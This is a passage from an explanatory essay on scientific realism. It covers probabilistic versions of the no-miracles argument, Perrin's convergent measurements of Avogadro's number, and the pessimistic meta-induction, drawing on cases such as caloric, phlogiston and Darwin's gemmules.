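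Nyström answers that if we know nothing else about the new forecaster, the group's record is the best guide we have. If we know something more, we should use it, but anyone who claims that the new theory is worse than its predecessors has to say why. This seems right, but we nearly always know something more about a scientific theory, so the simple calculation will rarely be enough on its own.

Boge also argues from theories that contradict one another. Nuclear physicists use several successful models of the atomic nucleus that make incompatible assumptions. For example, some assume that the interactions inside the nucleus are strong, and others that they are negligible. Suppose the theories in some field fall into ten equally large groups, and no two groups can both be approximately true. Then at most one theory in ten is approximately true. If approximately true theories succeed with the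 original probability of 0.9 and other theories with 0.1, the field's success rate could not exceed 0.18. If physicists find a success rate of 0.3, at least one of these suppositions must be wrong.

Nyström says that the realist should then give up the assumption that false theories rarely succeed, and may keep the estimate of the success rate. This reply shows what he wants to show, that the argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't help the realist much in such a field. For the success rate to be 0.3, false theories would have to succeed at least 23% of the time, and a successful theory would have at most a 30% chance of being approximately true.

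### Theories that last

Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, adds another kind of evidence, how long a theory has lasted without major change. His model is about empirical adequacy and not truth, so van Fraassen could accept all of it.

He first leaves stability out. He supposes that an empirically adequate theory always succeeds and an inadequate one succeeds a quarter of the time, since scientists get good results from many theories they know to be false, such as Newton's. One success then makes adequacy more likely than not only if its probability was already above one fifth. (Sprenger gives one third, but one fifth is what follows from his own inequality.)

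The fuller model includes the theory's rivals, which are theories that fit the present data but make different predictions about the future, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If there are *j* rivals, Sprenger gives the theory a probability of 1/(*j* + 1) of being the adequate one. He gives a successful theory the same probability of surviving for several decades, because scientists are more likely to find a rival and switch to it when there are more of them. A theory that has survived therefore probably has few rivals.

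If there is only a 1% chance that the theory has no rivals, then on Sprenger's assumptions it starts with a probability of about 5% of being empirically adequate. Success raises this to about 16%, and decades of stability raise it to about 68%, so stability contributes far more than success. If the chance of no rivals is 10%, the probability of empirical adequacy in the model is 56% even when inadequate theories *always* succeed, in which case success is no evidence at all.

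So the result depends on whether stability would be surprising if there were many rivals. It would not be surprising if scientists were attached to their theories or rarely looked for alternatives. Sprenger gets similar results when he assumes scientists are slower to switch theories, but he grants that stability adds little if they are very reluctant to switch.

The evidence for stability comes from Ludwig Fahrbach. He estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and says that the periodic table, the theory of evolution and other fundamental theories have survived it. Sprenger does not vouch for this history. He notes that biologists have kept the principle of natural selection while arguing fiercely about what "fitness" means, so a theory may be less stable than it looks. He concludes that the argument may be strong in one discipline and weak in another.

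### Going back to explanation

A realist might avoid probabilities by saying that a "miracle" is something with no explanation, not something improbable, and that approximate truth is the best explanation of success. Dyck thinks this leaves the realist worse off.

She needs a way to rank explanations, and there is no agreed way to do it. If her ranking leads her to revise her beliefs in a way that violates Bayes's theorem, someone who knows how she revises them can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that together guarantee a loss. If she follows the theorem, she must again justify a value for P(T), this time by arguing from the simplicity or unifying power of some theories. An anti-realist will ask why simple theories should be true more often than other theories.

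Dyck's main point concerns the pessimistic meta-induction, the argument that since many successful past theories were false, successful present ones probably are too. A realist who accepts the probabilistic version has an answer, which Dyck credits to Peter Lewis. Most people who test positive for a rare disease are healthy, even when the test is good. Similarly, most successful past theories may have been false because true theories were rare, even though success was a good sign of truth. If scientists' methods have improved, true theories are now more common, and success is better evidence of truth than it used to be.

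The realist who relies on explanation holds that the success of today's theories needs an explanation and that only approximate truth provides one. She therefore cannot easily say that past false theories succeeded because a few of the many false theories were bound to. She would be accepting an explanation for past theories that she rejects for today's. Dyck concludes that both arguments fail when stated in terms of probability and become more plausible when stated in terms of explanation. The realist could instead say that parts of the old theories were true and that those parts explain their success, but she would then have to show which parts, and her argument would no longer be the simple one from success to truth.

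### What realists have to know independently

Dawid and Hartmann's repair requires three figures: how often theories in a field succeed, how often approximately true ones do, and how often false ones do. People can find the first by agreeing on a list of theories and counting the successes. To find the other two, they have to sort some theories into approximately true and false by a method that does not rely on success.

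Doctors can do this for a disease, because infected people eventually develop symptoms, and a slower or more expensive test can confirm the result of a cheap one. Researchers can sometimes do something similar with an AI system by examining its internal structure. Magnus and Callender point out that a true theory never develops further symptoms of being true. Realists have proposed candidates, such as novel predictions or repeated successes in different areas, but these are stricter kinds of success, and we would still need to know how often false theories achieve them.

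Magnus and Callender are more hopeful about arguments that particular things exist. The theory of the weak nuclear force required a W particle, and when physicists looked for it, they saw events that matched the theory's predictions. Other processes can produce similar events, but the physicists could calculate how often that happens from separately tested theories of other particles and collisions. This gave them an independent estimate of how likely their evidence would be if there were no W particle, whereas the general argument has to assume the corresponding figure. A critic can ask how they knew that those other theories were reliable. Magnus and Callender reply that someone who keeps asking this is raising a general doubt about whether we can know anything, rather than a problem about the W particle.

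## Does success in many different applications count for more?

Newton worked out his law of gravity mainly from the motions of the planets and the Moon, but it also explained the tides and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called this a "consilience of inductions", meaning that a theory drawn from one class of facts also explains a quite different class. He considered it among the strongest evidence a theory could have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, Whewell and the astronomer John Herschel believed that successful predictions could be legitimate proof of a theory, which Popper later denied.

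Success in many different applications does seem to count for more, even though it isn't proof. A theorist can shape a false theory to fit the facts she has in mind, and she may get lucky once, but it is harder to see how her theory would also happen to fit facts she wasn't considering, such as the tides.

### The arithmetic of several successes

In the earlier example, 1% of theories are approximately true, and these succeed with probability 0.9, while false ones succeed with probability 0.1. One success therefore raises the probability that a theory is approximately true from 1% to only about 8%.

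Now suppose scientists test 100,000 such theories in three different applications each. If the tests are independent, 729 of the 1,000 approximately true theories pass all three (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and so do 99 of the 99,000 false ones (99,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A theory that passes all three therefore has about an 88% chance of being approximately true (729/828).

"Independent" here means that passing one test does not make a false theory more likely to pass another. Often it does, because a false theory may have passed the first test by getting some regularity right, and that may also help it pass the second. If a false theory that has passed the first test passes each later one with probability 0.5, then 2,475 false theories pass all three, and a theory that passes all three has a probability of 729/3,204, or about 23%, of being approximately true. If the later tests repeat the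 first, every theory that passed once passes again, and the extra tests provide no further evidence.

| Successes | Independent tests | False theories pass later tests half the time | Later tests repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 45% | 14% | 8% |
| 3 | 88% | 23% | 8% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 63% | 8% |

With the middle column's dependence, a theory needs nine successes to do better than three independent ones.

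*Bayesian "No Miracles Argument" and the priors of truth* claims that a few more correct novel predictions bring a theory's probability close to 1, even if it starts low. In one of its calculations, a true hypothesis is certain to make the correct prediction and a false one has a 0.00003 probability of doing so. A theory that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being true then reaches about 3% after one correct prediction and 99.9% after two, if the two are independent. But if a false theory that got the first prediction right would get the second right half the time, two correct predictions raise the theory's probability to only about 6%.

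Menke (2014), in *Does the miracle argument embody a base rate fallacy?*, accepts the base-rate objection to arguments from a single theory's success, but thinks we can learn the base rate from how successes are distributed among competing theories. If successes are accidental, we can predict their distribution without knowing how many theories are approximately true. For example, if 1,000 false theories each face three independent tests and pass each with probability 0.1, we should expect about 27 to have two successes and one to have three. If historians found 100 theories with three successes, accident could not explain that many.

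There must then be a reason why certain theories succeed repeatedly, but the reason need not be that they are true. If false theories pass later tests half the time, about 25 of the 1,000 will pass all three. Dyck notes that Menke is concerned with theories scientists have already selected, which makes it more likely that false theories will succeed repeatedly in this way.

### Counting molecules in many ways

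The best-known case of agreement between different applications is the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as two grams of hydrogen. Perrin suspended tiny, equal grains of a plant resin in water and counted them at different heights. The grains thin out towards the top, as air does on a mountain, and how quickly they thin out depends on their weight in water and the energy of their random motion. Perrin could find the weight and so calculate the energy. He assumed that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule. The gas laws give the total energy for a standard amount of gas, so he could divide that total by the average energy of one molecule to get the number of molecules.

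Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, compared his results with values that he and others had derived from very different phenomena. These are some of them:

| Phenomenon | Avogadro's number, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Thinning-out of grains with height | 7.05 |
| Distance the grains wander in a given time | 7.15 |
| Rotation of the grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
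| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Electric charge on fine dust | 6.4 |
| Electric charge radiated by radium | 6.2 |
| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

Perrin thought that nobody free of prejudice could consider such varied phenomena without being strongly impressed by the agreement. He added that the methods could not have influenced one another, even unconsciously. He gave the example of a physicist called Moulin, who made the helium calculation only after Perrin had published. Moulin therefore did not influence Perrin, but Perrin could have influenced Moulin. Even so, Moulin had little room to steer the result, because he took his figures from other people's measurements.

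The methods did share some assumptions. All three radium values depend on Ernest Rutherford's estimate that a gram of radium emits 34 billion alpha particles a second. Each value is proportional to that figure, so if Rutherford had overestimated it by 10%, all three would have been 10% too high and would have agreed just as well. Rutherford reduced this risk by counting the particles in two ways, from electrical pulses and from flashes on a screen, and the counts agreed to within 1 or 2%. The calculations from dust and from wandering grains both use Stokes's law, which gives the drag on a small sphere moving through a fluid. Perrin checked separately that the law holds for grains as small as his.

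So whether two tests are independent depends on what could make them both go wrong. Experiments in different sciences can share a faulty assumption, and so can AI benchmarks on different subjects. Scientists can test the shared assumption separately, as Perrin did, or use a method that doesn't need it. For example, the infrared value depends on neither Stokes's law nor Rutherford's count.

Four of the values in the table lie between 7.05 and 7.15, and Perrin thought 7.05 the most probable. The modern value is about 6.02, so all four were at least 17% too high. Two come from grains and two from radium, so their close agreement seems to have been largely luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the looser agreement across the whole table, because nobody could have guessed the number to within a factor of ten without some theory of molecules.

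### When repeating a test is better than varying it

In their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that varied evidence sometimes confirms a hypothesis less than uniform evidence does. Their cases involve instruments that may not work. For example, a detector might have a one in five chance of working. A working detector always gives the right answer, and a broken one answers at random, with "yes" one time in five. The hypothesis starts out as likely to be true as false.

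Two "yes" answers from two separate detectors raise the probability of the hypothesis to about 84%. Two from the same detector raise it to about 88%, because a broken detector would rarely answer "yes" twice running, so the second "yes" is evidence that the detector works. With two detectors, we have only one answer from each by which to judge whether it works.

The result depends on how broken detectors behave. If a broken detector always repeats its first answer, a second "yes" from the same detector leaves the probability at about 69%, the same as after one "yes". A "yes" from each of two separate detectors still raises it to 84%. Repetition therefore helps against random faults, while variety protects against a fault that is the same every time, like an error in Rutherford's count.

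### Did Perrin show that molecules exist?

Wesley Salmon, in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, used Perrin's result to argue for a common cause. When many guests at a wedding fall ill on the same night, we suspect the food, because separate illnesses would be a strange coincidence. Perrin's experiments were physically separate too, and Salmon thought their agreement would be an astonishing coincidence if matter did not consist of molecules.

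Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) helps to show where the support comes from. According to Myrvold, a theory unifies two facts if, assuming the theory, one of them tells us more about the other. If we measure the support that a fact A gives a theory T by the logarithm of P(A | T)/P(A), then:

support from A and B together = support from A + support from B + (what A tells us about B if T is true − what A tells us about B anyway)

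Suppose physicists have no idea what Avogadro's number is, so the first measurement is equally likely to fall into any of 50 ranges, whether or not there are molecules. On its own, that measurement is no evidence for molecules. But if there are molecules, a second measurement by another method should fall into the same range, say with probability 0.9. If there are none, and the methods are unrelated, the chance is only 1 in 50. Agreement is therefore 45 times as likely if there are molecules. Starting again from 1%, two agreeing measurements raise the probability of molecules to 31%, and three raise it to 95%. A result as vague as the one from the blue sky would add much less, because it could easily agree by luck.

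In a later paper, Myrvold argued that proposing a common origin for several facts gives a theory no support beyond what it gets from making some of those facts a guide to others. If he is right, Salmon's common cause is supported because it makes one measurement a guide to the others, and it gets no extra support from being a satisfying explanation.

This calculation assumes that if there are no molecules, the measurements are unrelated. An empiricist can say that they may be related even without molecules, since a theory that is empirically adequate but false would lead us to expect the same agreement. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, goes further and argues that Perrin did not prove that molecules are real.

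On van Fraassen's account, the trouble with nineteenth-century molecular theory was that it included quantities nobody could measure, such as the mass and number of the molecules. Following the mathematician Hermann Weyl, he says that scientists expect to be able to determine every important quantity in a theory by measurement, and to get the same value by different methods. Physicists therefore added hypotheses connecting the molecular quantities to things they could measure. For example, Avogadro's number multiplied by the smallest electric charge equals a quantity chemists already knew from passing currents through solutions, so measuring either the number or the charge gives the other. By Perrin's time, physicists needed to measure only one more quantity to work out the rest. Perrin measured it and found that different methods agreed.

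Such measurements rely on the theory they support. Atwood's machine, an eighteenth-century device, compares two masses by hanging them over a pulley and measuring their acceleration, but the comparison is correct only if Newton's laws hold. Van Fraassen accepts this and thinks all evidence is relative to theory in this way. The measurements are still evidence, because they could have disagreed.

Results from different applications of the atomic theory had disagreed before. In the 1820s, the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and could not reconcile the results with the theory. He later said he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. Van Fraassen takes this as a complaint that the measurements did not fit together, though philosophers often take it as hostility to unobservable things. Another failure concerned the ratio of the heat needed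 to warm a gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. The ratio should be about 1.67 if molecules are smooth, rigid spheres, but experiments gave 1.4, and in 1860 James Clerk Maxwell wrote that this overturned the whole hypothesis.

The problem was still unsolved when Perrin published, so a list of only the theory's successes makes it look better supported than it was. If approximately true theories fail a test with probability 0.1 and false ones with probability 0.9, one failure cancels one success. A theory with three independent successes and one failure then has a 45% probability of being approximately true, compared with 88% if the failure is left out.

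Van Fraassen also points out that Perrin modelled molecules as hard, elastic spheres, although physicists already knew they could not be, and that Perrin assumed from the start that matter consists of particles. Perrin even explained how to do without Avogadro's number. If one formula gives it in terms of radium's decay and another in terms of the motion of grains, we can set the two equal and get an equation that relates only observable things.

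But Perrin did not conclude that molecules were dispensable. He wrote that scientists become aware of the underlying reality of molecules when they find such equations. Without the idea of molecules, we would have had no reason to expect radium's decay to be related to grains in water.

Van Fraassen has a good case about what the physicists were trying to do, but their aims don't settle what their results are evidence for. A method of counting something can also be evidence that the thing exists. Agreement on a number might show only that it is a useful conversion factor between phenomena, like the number of joules in a calorie. But such agreement is only part of the evidence that matter and electricity come in separate units. Rutherford saw individual flashes when alpha particles hit his screen, and when H.A. Wilson applied an electric field to a cloud of charged droplets, it split into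 two or three clouds whose charges were in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3.

### Theories that are refitted to each application

Success in many applications counts for less if someone adjusts the theory to each one. Van Fraassen gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Clark Glymour, of a test that a theory could fail. A theorist believes that a gas's pressure multiplied by its volume equals its temperature multiplied by some constant. She measures a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30, so the constant has to be 0.2. When the pressure is 3 and the volume is 1, the temperature should be 15. If it were 11, no constant would fit both cases. But if she could choose a new constant each time, any temperature would fit, and she could succeed with a hundred gases without learning whether her theory was right.

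A framework with three adjustable constants can often be made to match any three measurements. Suppose a theorist applies it to ten problems with five measurements each. If she refits the constants for every problem, she uses 30 measurements for fitting and has 20 left to test the framework. If she fits the constants once and keeps them, she uses three and has 47 left.

Astronomers refitted Ptolemy's astronomy in this way. They gave each planet its own circles and worked out their sizes and speeds from observations of that planet, so success with Mars did not restrict what they could say about Jupiter. They also had to build the one-year period into each planet's circles separately, whereas Copernicus traced it to the Earth's orbit for all of them. Myrvold uses this as an example of unification, since on Copernicus's theory we can learn something about the other planets from the apparent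 motion of one.

Once astronomers using Ptolemy's system had fitted the circles for Mars, they could predict its position years ahead, and those predictions were novel in Musgrave's sense. Such successes are evidence for each planet's model separately, but weaker evidence for the general idea that planets move on circles around a stationary Earth, because with enough circles an astronomer can reproduce almost any regular path.

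Physicists in Perrin's time also partly refitted molecular theory to different applications. They treated molecules as spheres where that worked and made other assumptions elsewhere, and they had to leave out vibrations they otherwise believed in when calculating how gases absorb heat. But they did not choose a new Avogadro's number for each phenomenon. The breadth of Perrin's evidence therefore supports the existence of molecules and the approximate value of Avogadro's number much more strongly than any particular account of what molecules are like.

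## Do past theories that succeeded and were false defeat the inference?

Molecules turned out to exist, but scientists have also had great success with theories about things that don't exist. Nineteenth-century physicists treated light as waves in the ether, an invisible medium filling all space, and James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Physicists later gave up the ether. The pessimistic meta-induction is based on cases like this.

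The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces this worry to a quarrel in 1890s Paris over the "bankruptcy of science". Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that our descendants would regard some of our science much as we regard medieval scholasticism. The best-known modern version is in Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has explained a broad range of things and led to confirmed predictions, and he lists twelve theories that he thinks met this standard.

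| Theory | Central claim, now rejected |
|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | Solid, transparent spheres carry the planets |
| Humoral medicine | Illness is an imbalance among the body's fluids |
| Effluvial theory of static electricity | Electrified bodies give off streams of fine matter |
| Catastrophist geology | A worldwide flood shaped the Earth's surface |
| Phlogiston | Burning things give off a special substance |
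| Caloric | Heat is a weightless fluid |
| Vibratory theory of heat | Heat is a vibration in an invisible medium |
| Vital forces | A special force drives living bodies |
| Electromagnetic ether | A medium filling space carries electric and magnetic effects |
| Optical ether | A medium filling space carries light |
| Circular inertia | An undisturbed body keeps moving in a circle |
| Spontaneous generation | Living things arise from non-living matter |

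Laudan also argues that if there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes could be approximately true, however well confirmed it was. By the same reasoning, the theories of caloric and the ether were not approximately true, since neither exists. He adds that for every highly successful past theory whose central objects exist, one could find "half a dozen" whose central objects don't. He introduces this figure with "I daresay" and does not support it with a count.

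He also gives examples of theories that were badly wrong about objects that do exist. Between 1920 and 1960, geologists explained much about the Earth's crust, though most of them denied that continents move sideways.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier, Pierre-Simon Laplace and many others explained heat as a fluid called caloric. In their theory, caloric particles repel one another but are attracted to ordinary matter. When caloric flows into a body, the body gets hotter and expands. Some caloric can also combine with matter and become latent, so that a thermometer no longer registers it. This was their explanation of why melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer.

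The theory's most impressive success concerned sound. Newton had calculated the speed of sound from the pressure and density of air:

speed = √(pressure / density)

For air at 0°C, this gives about 280 metres per second, but the true speed is about 331. Newton's formula assumes that air stays at the same temperature while a sound wave squeezes it. Laplace realised that the squeezing is too quick for this. According to the caloric theory, compression forces latent caloric out of combination, and the freed caloric warms the air and raises its pressure further. The air therefore springs back harder than Newton supposed, and the sound travels faster. Laplace's corrected formula, published in 1816, is:

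speed = √(γ × pressure / density)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. A few years later, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter measured this ratio as about 1.37, without using sound. With this value, Laplace's formula gives about 328 metres per second, within 1% of the true speed.

Scientists had known the speed of sound for over a century, but they hadn't used it to build the caloric theory, so the theory's prediction of it was novel in Musgrave's sense. Laplace knew he needed a higher figure than Newton's, but he could not choose the ratio γ to get it. In 1860, molecular theory predicted the wrong value for γ. So for a time, caloric theory, which we now think false, did better with γ than molecular theory, which we think roughly true.

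Count Rumford had already noticed in the 1790s that boring a cannon produces heat for as long as it continues, which would be odd if the metal contained a limited stock of fluid. In the 1840s, James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, and physicists came to see heat as a form of energy. They kept Laplace's formula, because it requires only that quick compression warms air and that the heat has no time to escape. Many realists conclude that the formula's success never supported the belief in a fluid.

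### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists who followed Georg Ernst Stahl believed that everything that burns contains phlogiston and gives it off as it burns. They thought a metal consisted of phlogiston and a powdery "calx", so a rusting metal was slowly losing its phlogiston. Charcoal leaves very little ash, so they took it to be rich in phlogiston. That explained why heating a calx with charcoal restores the metal. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can absorb no more phlogiston.

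The phlogiston theory led to at least one striking prediction. Joseph Priestley came to believe that "inflammable air", the gas we call hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, a hot calx should absorb the gas and turn back into metal. In the early 1780s he used a lens to heat red lead, a calx of lead, in a jar of inflammable air. The gas disappeared and lead formed.

Chemists now know that red lead is a compound of lead and oxygen, and that the hydrogen removes the oxygen to form water. The phlogiston theory got the right answer because, in many reactions, chemists can replace "loses phlogiston" with "gains oxygen". The theory's great difficulty was that metals become heavier when they turn into calx, although they are supposed to lose phlogiston. Lavoisier attributed the extra weight to the oxygen they absorb, and most chemists had accepted his account by the end of the century.

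Priestley's experiment is awkward for realists because he predicted the result from a belief about phlogiston, which does not exist. But his success was not a miracle, because we can explain it from the true chemistry, much as Smart's astronomer could explain Ptolemy's success from the Earth's orbit.

### Two arguments from one list

Some philosophers argue by induction from Laudan's list that, because most successful theories of the past were false, most successful theories of the present are probably false too. This argument's strength depends on whether past theories are similar enough to present ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the argument ignores the evidence for present theories, since nobody would put humoral medicine on a par with modern medicine.

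Others treat the list as a set of counterexamples to the claim that success shows approximate truth. They conclude, more modestly, that present theories may be true but that their success is not a good reason to think so. This reading is closer to Laudan's own aim, since he presents his cases as evidence against the claim that a successful theory is probably approximately true.

In Psillos's reconstruction, the argument begins by granting that today's successful theories are approximately true. The theories of caloric, phlogiston and the ether must then be false, because today's theories contradict them. But those theories were successful too. So successful theories have often been false, and realists lose their reason for believing that today's theories are approximately true. Realists find the argument hard to escape because it uses their own belief in today's theories to show that the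 past ones were false, so the anti-realist needs no other way of recognising false theories.

Realists usually claim only that successful theories are *probably* approximately true, so one successful but false theory doesn't refute them. They do have to show that false successes are rare compared with true ones. If success is like flying and truth is like being a bird, Laudan's cases are like bats and insects, which fly without being birds. Flying insects are so numerous that most things that fly are not birds, which makes flying a poor sign of being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same analogy to defend realism, pointing out that the connection between flying and being a bird survives the discovery that kiwis can't fly. But a kiwi is a bird that doesn't fly, so it corresponds to a true theory that fails, not to a false one that succeeds.

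### Which cases are serious?

Realists often say they are defending only mature sciences. Laudan objects that some of them define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones as limiting cases. In that case, it is true by definition that theories in mature sciences survive in this way. He also points out that realists set out to explain why science succeeds, and immature sciences have had successes too.

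Musgrave counts only theories that made novel predictions, which is a less arbitrary restriction. It removes most of Laudan's list, including the humours, the vital forces and the crystalline spheres, but leaves caloric, phlogiston and the two ethers. For example, Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light waves in the ether correctly implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow. Someone who thinks eighteenth-century chemistry was immature can drop phlogiston as well, but not the optical ether, because nineteenth-century optics was as mature as any science of its time.

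Later philosophers have added cases. Timothy Lyons lists thirteen theories and Peter Vickers twenty, with some overlap. Both include Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. Electrons do not move like that, but Bohr used the model to argue that certain spectral lines, which others had attributed to hydrogen, came from helium atoms that had lost an electron. When the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measurements were slightly off, Bohr allowed for the motion of the nucleus. His model then implied that a certain constant was 4.00163 times as large for helium as for hydrogen, and Fowler's measurements gave 4.0016.

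Bohr's model is a less damaging case than caloric, because electrons and nuclei exist and a realist can say he was roughly right about them. Vickers's list also includes the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. It gave the distance of Uranus to within about 2% before anyone had discovered the planet, but it was wrong about Neptune by nearly 30%. Since nobody has found a convincing reason for the rule, its success with Uranus may well have been luck.

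So the stricter standard leaves a much shorter list, but some of the theories on it were among the best of their time, and a realist can't dismiss those as bad science.

### Could success be a reliable test anyway?

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that realists don't need to dispute the history because, as in the earlier comparison with medical tests, success can be a reliable test of truth even if most of the theories that pass it are false.

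Suppose every approximately true theory succeeds and only 5% of false ones do. In the table, scientists test 1,210 theories in an early period, when hardly any are approximately true, and another 1,210 in a later period, when about half are.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately true theories, all successful | 10 | 610 |
| False theories | 1,200 | 600 |
| False theories that succeed | 60 | 30 |
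| Successful theories that are approximately true | 10 of 70 (14%) | 610 of 640 (95%) |

In the early period, six successful theories are false for every one that is true, which is Laudan's ratio, but the test is equally reliable in both periods. A historian who knew only about the 70 early successes would be wrong to conclude that success is a bad test, or that most successful theories in the later period are false.

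This is a good objection to any argument that relies on Laudan's list alone. To find out how reliable success is, we would also need to know how many false theories failed. In the early period there would have to be 1,140 of them, and we can't tell from the list whether there were, because it contains only successes.

However, Laudan has evidence against the assumption that approximately true theories succeed. Eighteenth-century chemists had so little success with the idea of atoms that most abandoned it. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years, until geologists modified it heavily. If approximately true theories had succeeded only 5% of the time, like the false ones, success would not have been evidence of truth in either period.

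Lewis's argument shows only that Laudan's list is compatible with most of today's successful theories being approximately true. In the table, most successful theories in the later period are approximately true because we supposed that half of all theories in that period were. Realists still have to show that something like this holds today. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, rejects the charge that the pessimistic induction is a fallacy and concludes that realists were right to try to undermine its premises.

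### Are the cases a fair sample?

Laudan picked his examples because they were successful and false, and all of them date from before the twentieth century. Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, argues that these examples cannot support a generalisation about all theories. He collected 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. Of these 40, scientists still accepted about 72%, had abandoned 15%, and were still debating 12%.

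A random sample is better than a hand-picked one, but this one still has problems. Modern sources probably mention accepted theories more often than forgotten ones. A theory may also count as accepted only because nobody has had time to refute it. Similarly, counting divorces among couples who mostly married last year would underestimate how many marriages end in divorce. Finally, the debate is about whether theories are true, which is not the same as whether scientists accept them.

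Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, replies to the worry about recent theories. He thinks we should measure a theory's age by how much scientific work it has survived, not by how many years. The numbers of scientists and journal articles have both doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. From this growth, he estimates that scientists have done at least 80% of all their work since 1950. The same growth implies that they have done at least 95% since 1915, so every change of theory on Laudan's list happened during the first 5% of that work.

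Fahrbach illustrates this with theories of light. Between 1600 and 1915, physicists changed their theory of light at least four times, while scientists in all fields published about three million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. Scientists now publish more than six million articles a year, so at the same rate we should expect such a change every two months, but we see nothing like that. Fahrbach thinks anti-realists will struggle to find even one or two theories abandoned in the last 50 to 80 years that were as successful as the periodic table or the germ theory of disease.

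This depends on extra work producing extra tests. The philosopher Florian Müller doubts that the number of tests grows in proportion to the work, since making progress in an advanced science usually takes more work than establishing its basic results. Even so, a chemist who analyses a new compound could in principle find something that doesn't fit the periodic table, and chemists have analysed millions of compounds.

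The more serious objection is that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. If the total amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, about 80% of it always dates from the last 46 years. A physicist in 1900 could therefore have said that 80% of all scientific work had been done since about 1854, and that belief in the ether had survived all of it. He would have been wrong to conclude from these correct figures that the ether was safe. Wray (2018) accuses Fahrbach and Devitt of tacitly claiming a privileged position for the present in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*.

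In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach argues that today's best theories are far more successful than those the physicist in 1900 relied on, and than any other theory that scientists later refuted. He attributes this to the enormous increase in the amount and quality of evidence in recent decades. He recognises that a critic can ask why today's level of success should be high enough, rather than a level that scientists will reach in a few centuries.

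The record from 1900 is also less bad than the objection suggests. A biologist or chemist who used Fahrbach's argument then would have been right about evolution and the periodic table. The argument would have failed mainly in fundamental physics, which Fahrbach leaves out of his list because he thinks it needs separate treatment. This omission makes his case more believable, but it excludes some of the theories that realists most want to defend. He also notes that some of his examples, such as the past ice ages, concern things people could have observed if they had been there. Van Fraassen could accept such theories without becoming a realist.

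### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* focuses on past scientists rather than their theories. Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out its rivals, which is reliable only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the available evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He concludes that we should expect today's scientists to be missing such alternatives too.

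One of Stanford's main cases is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and produce the same part in the child. On this theory, a child has its father's nose because particles from his nose helped to build it. Darwin never seriously considered that both noses might result from hereditary material that the father had inherited and that his nose had not helped to produce. His cousin Francis Galton later developed a theory along these lines. According to Stanford, Darwin had trouble even understanding the idea when Galton put it to him, though it fitted the evidence at least as well as Darwin's own theory.

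August Weismann accepted that parents pass on inherited material, but he supposed that it divides up as an embryo grows, so that a muscle cell receives only the part for making muscle. He too missed the possibility that nearly every cell might keep the whole set and different cells might use different parts of it, which is roughly what biologists now believe.

Lewis's reply works less well against Stanford's argument, which rests on evidence that a particular way of choosing theories leaves out good candidates, not on a count of true and false successes. Stanford's argument is also more limited than Laudan's, because a failure to imagine rivals matters less where scientists do not rely on elimination, as when they measure one quantity by many independent methods.

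One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that new theories often keep much of the old ones, so the alternatives nobody has thought of may not be radically different. This helps if today's theory of heredity is replaced by one that still includes DNA, but it would not have helped Darwin, who was wrong about where the hereditary material comes from. Devitt argues instead that scientists have become much better at finding out about unobservable things. Far more scientists are also looking for alternatives now than in Darwin's day. Kyle Stanford answers in a 2015 paper that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists less willing to pursue radical ideas, in which case more scientists would not necessarily mean more alternatives.

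Fahrbach reads Stanford as largely trusting present theories when they make the kinds of predictions that have already succeeded, and doubting them mainly when they make new kinds. Stanford does not advise anyone to stop using these theories.

### Which present claims are safe?

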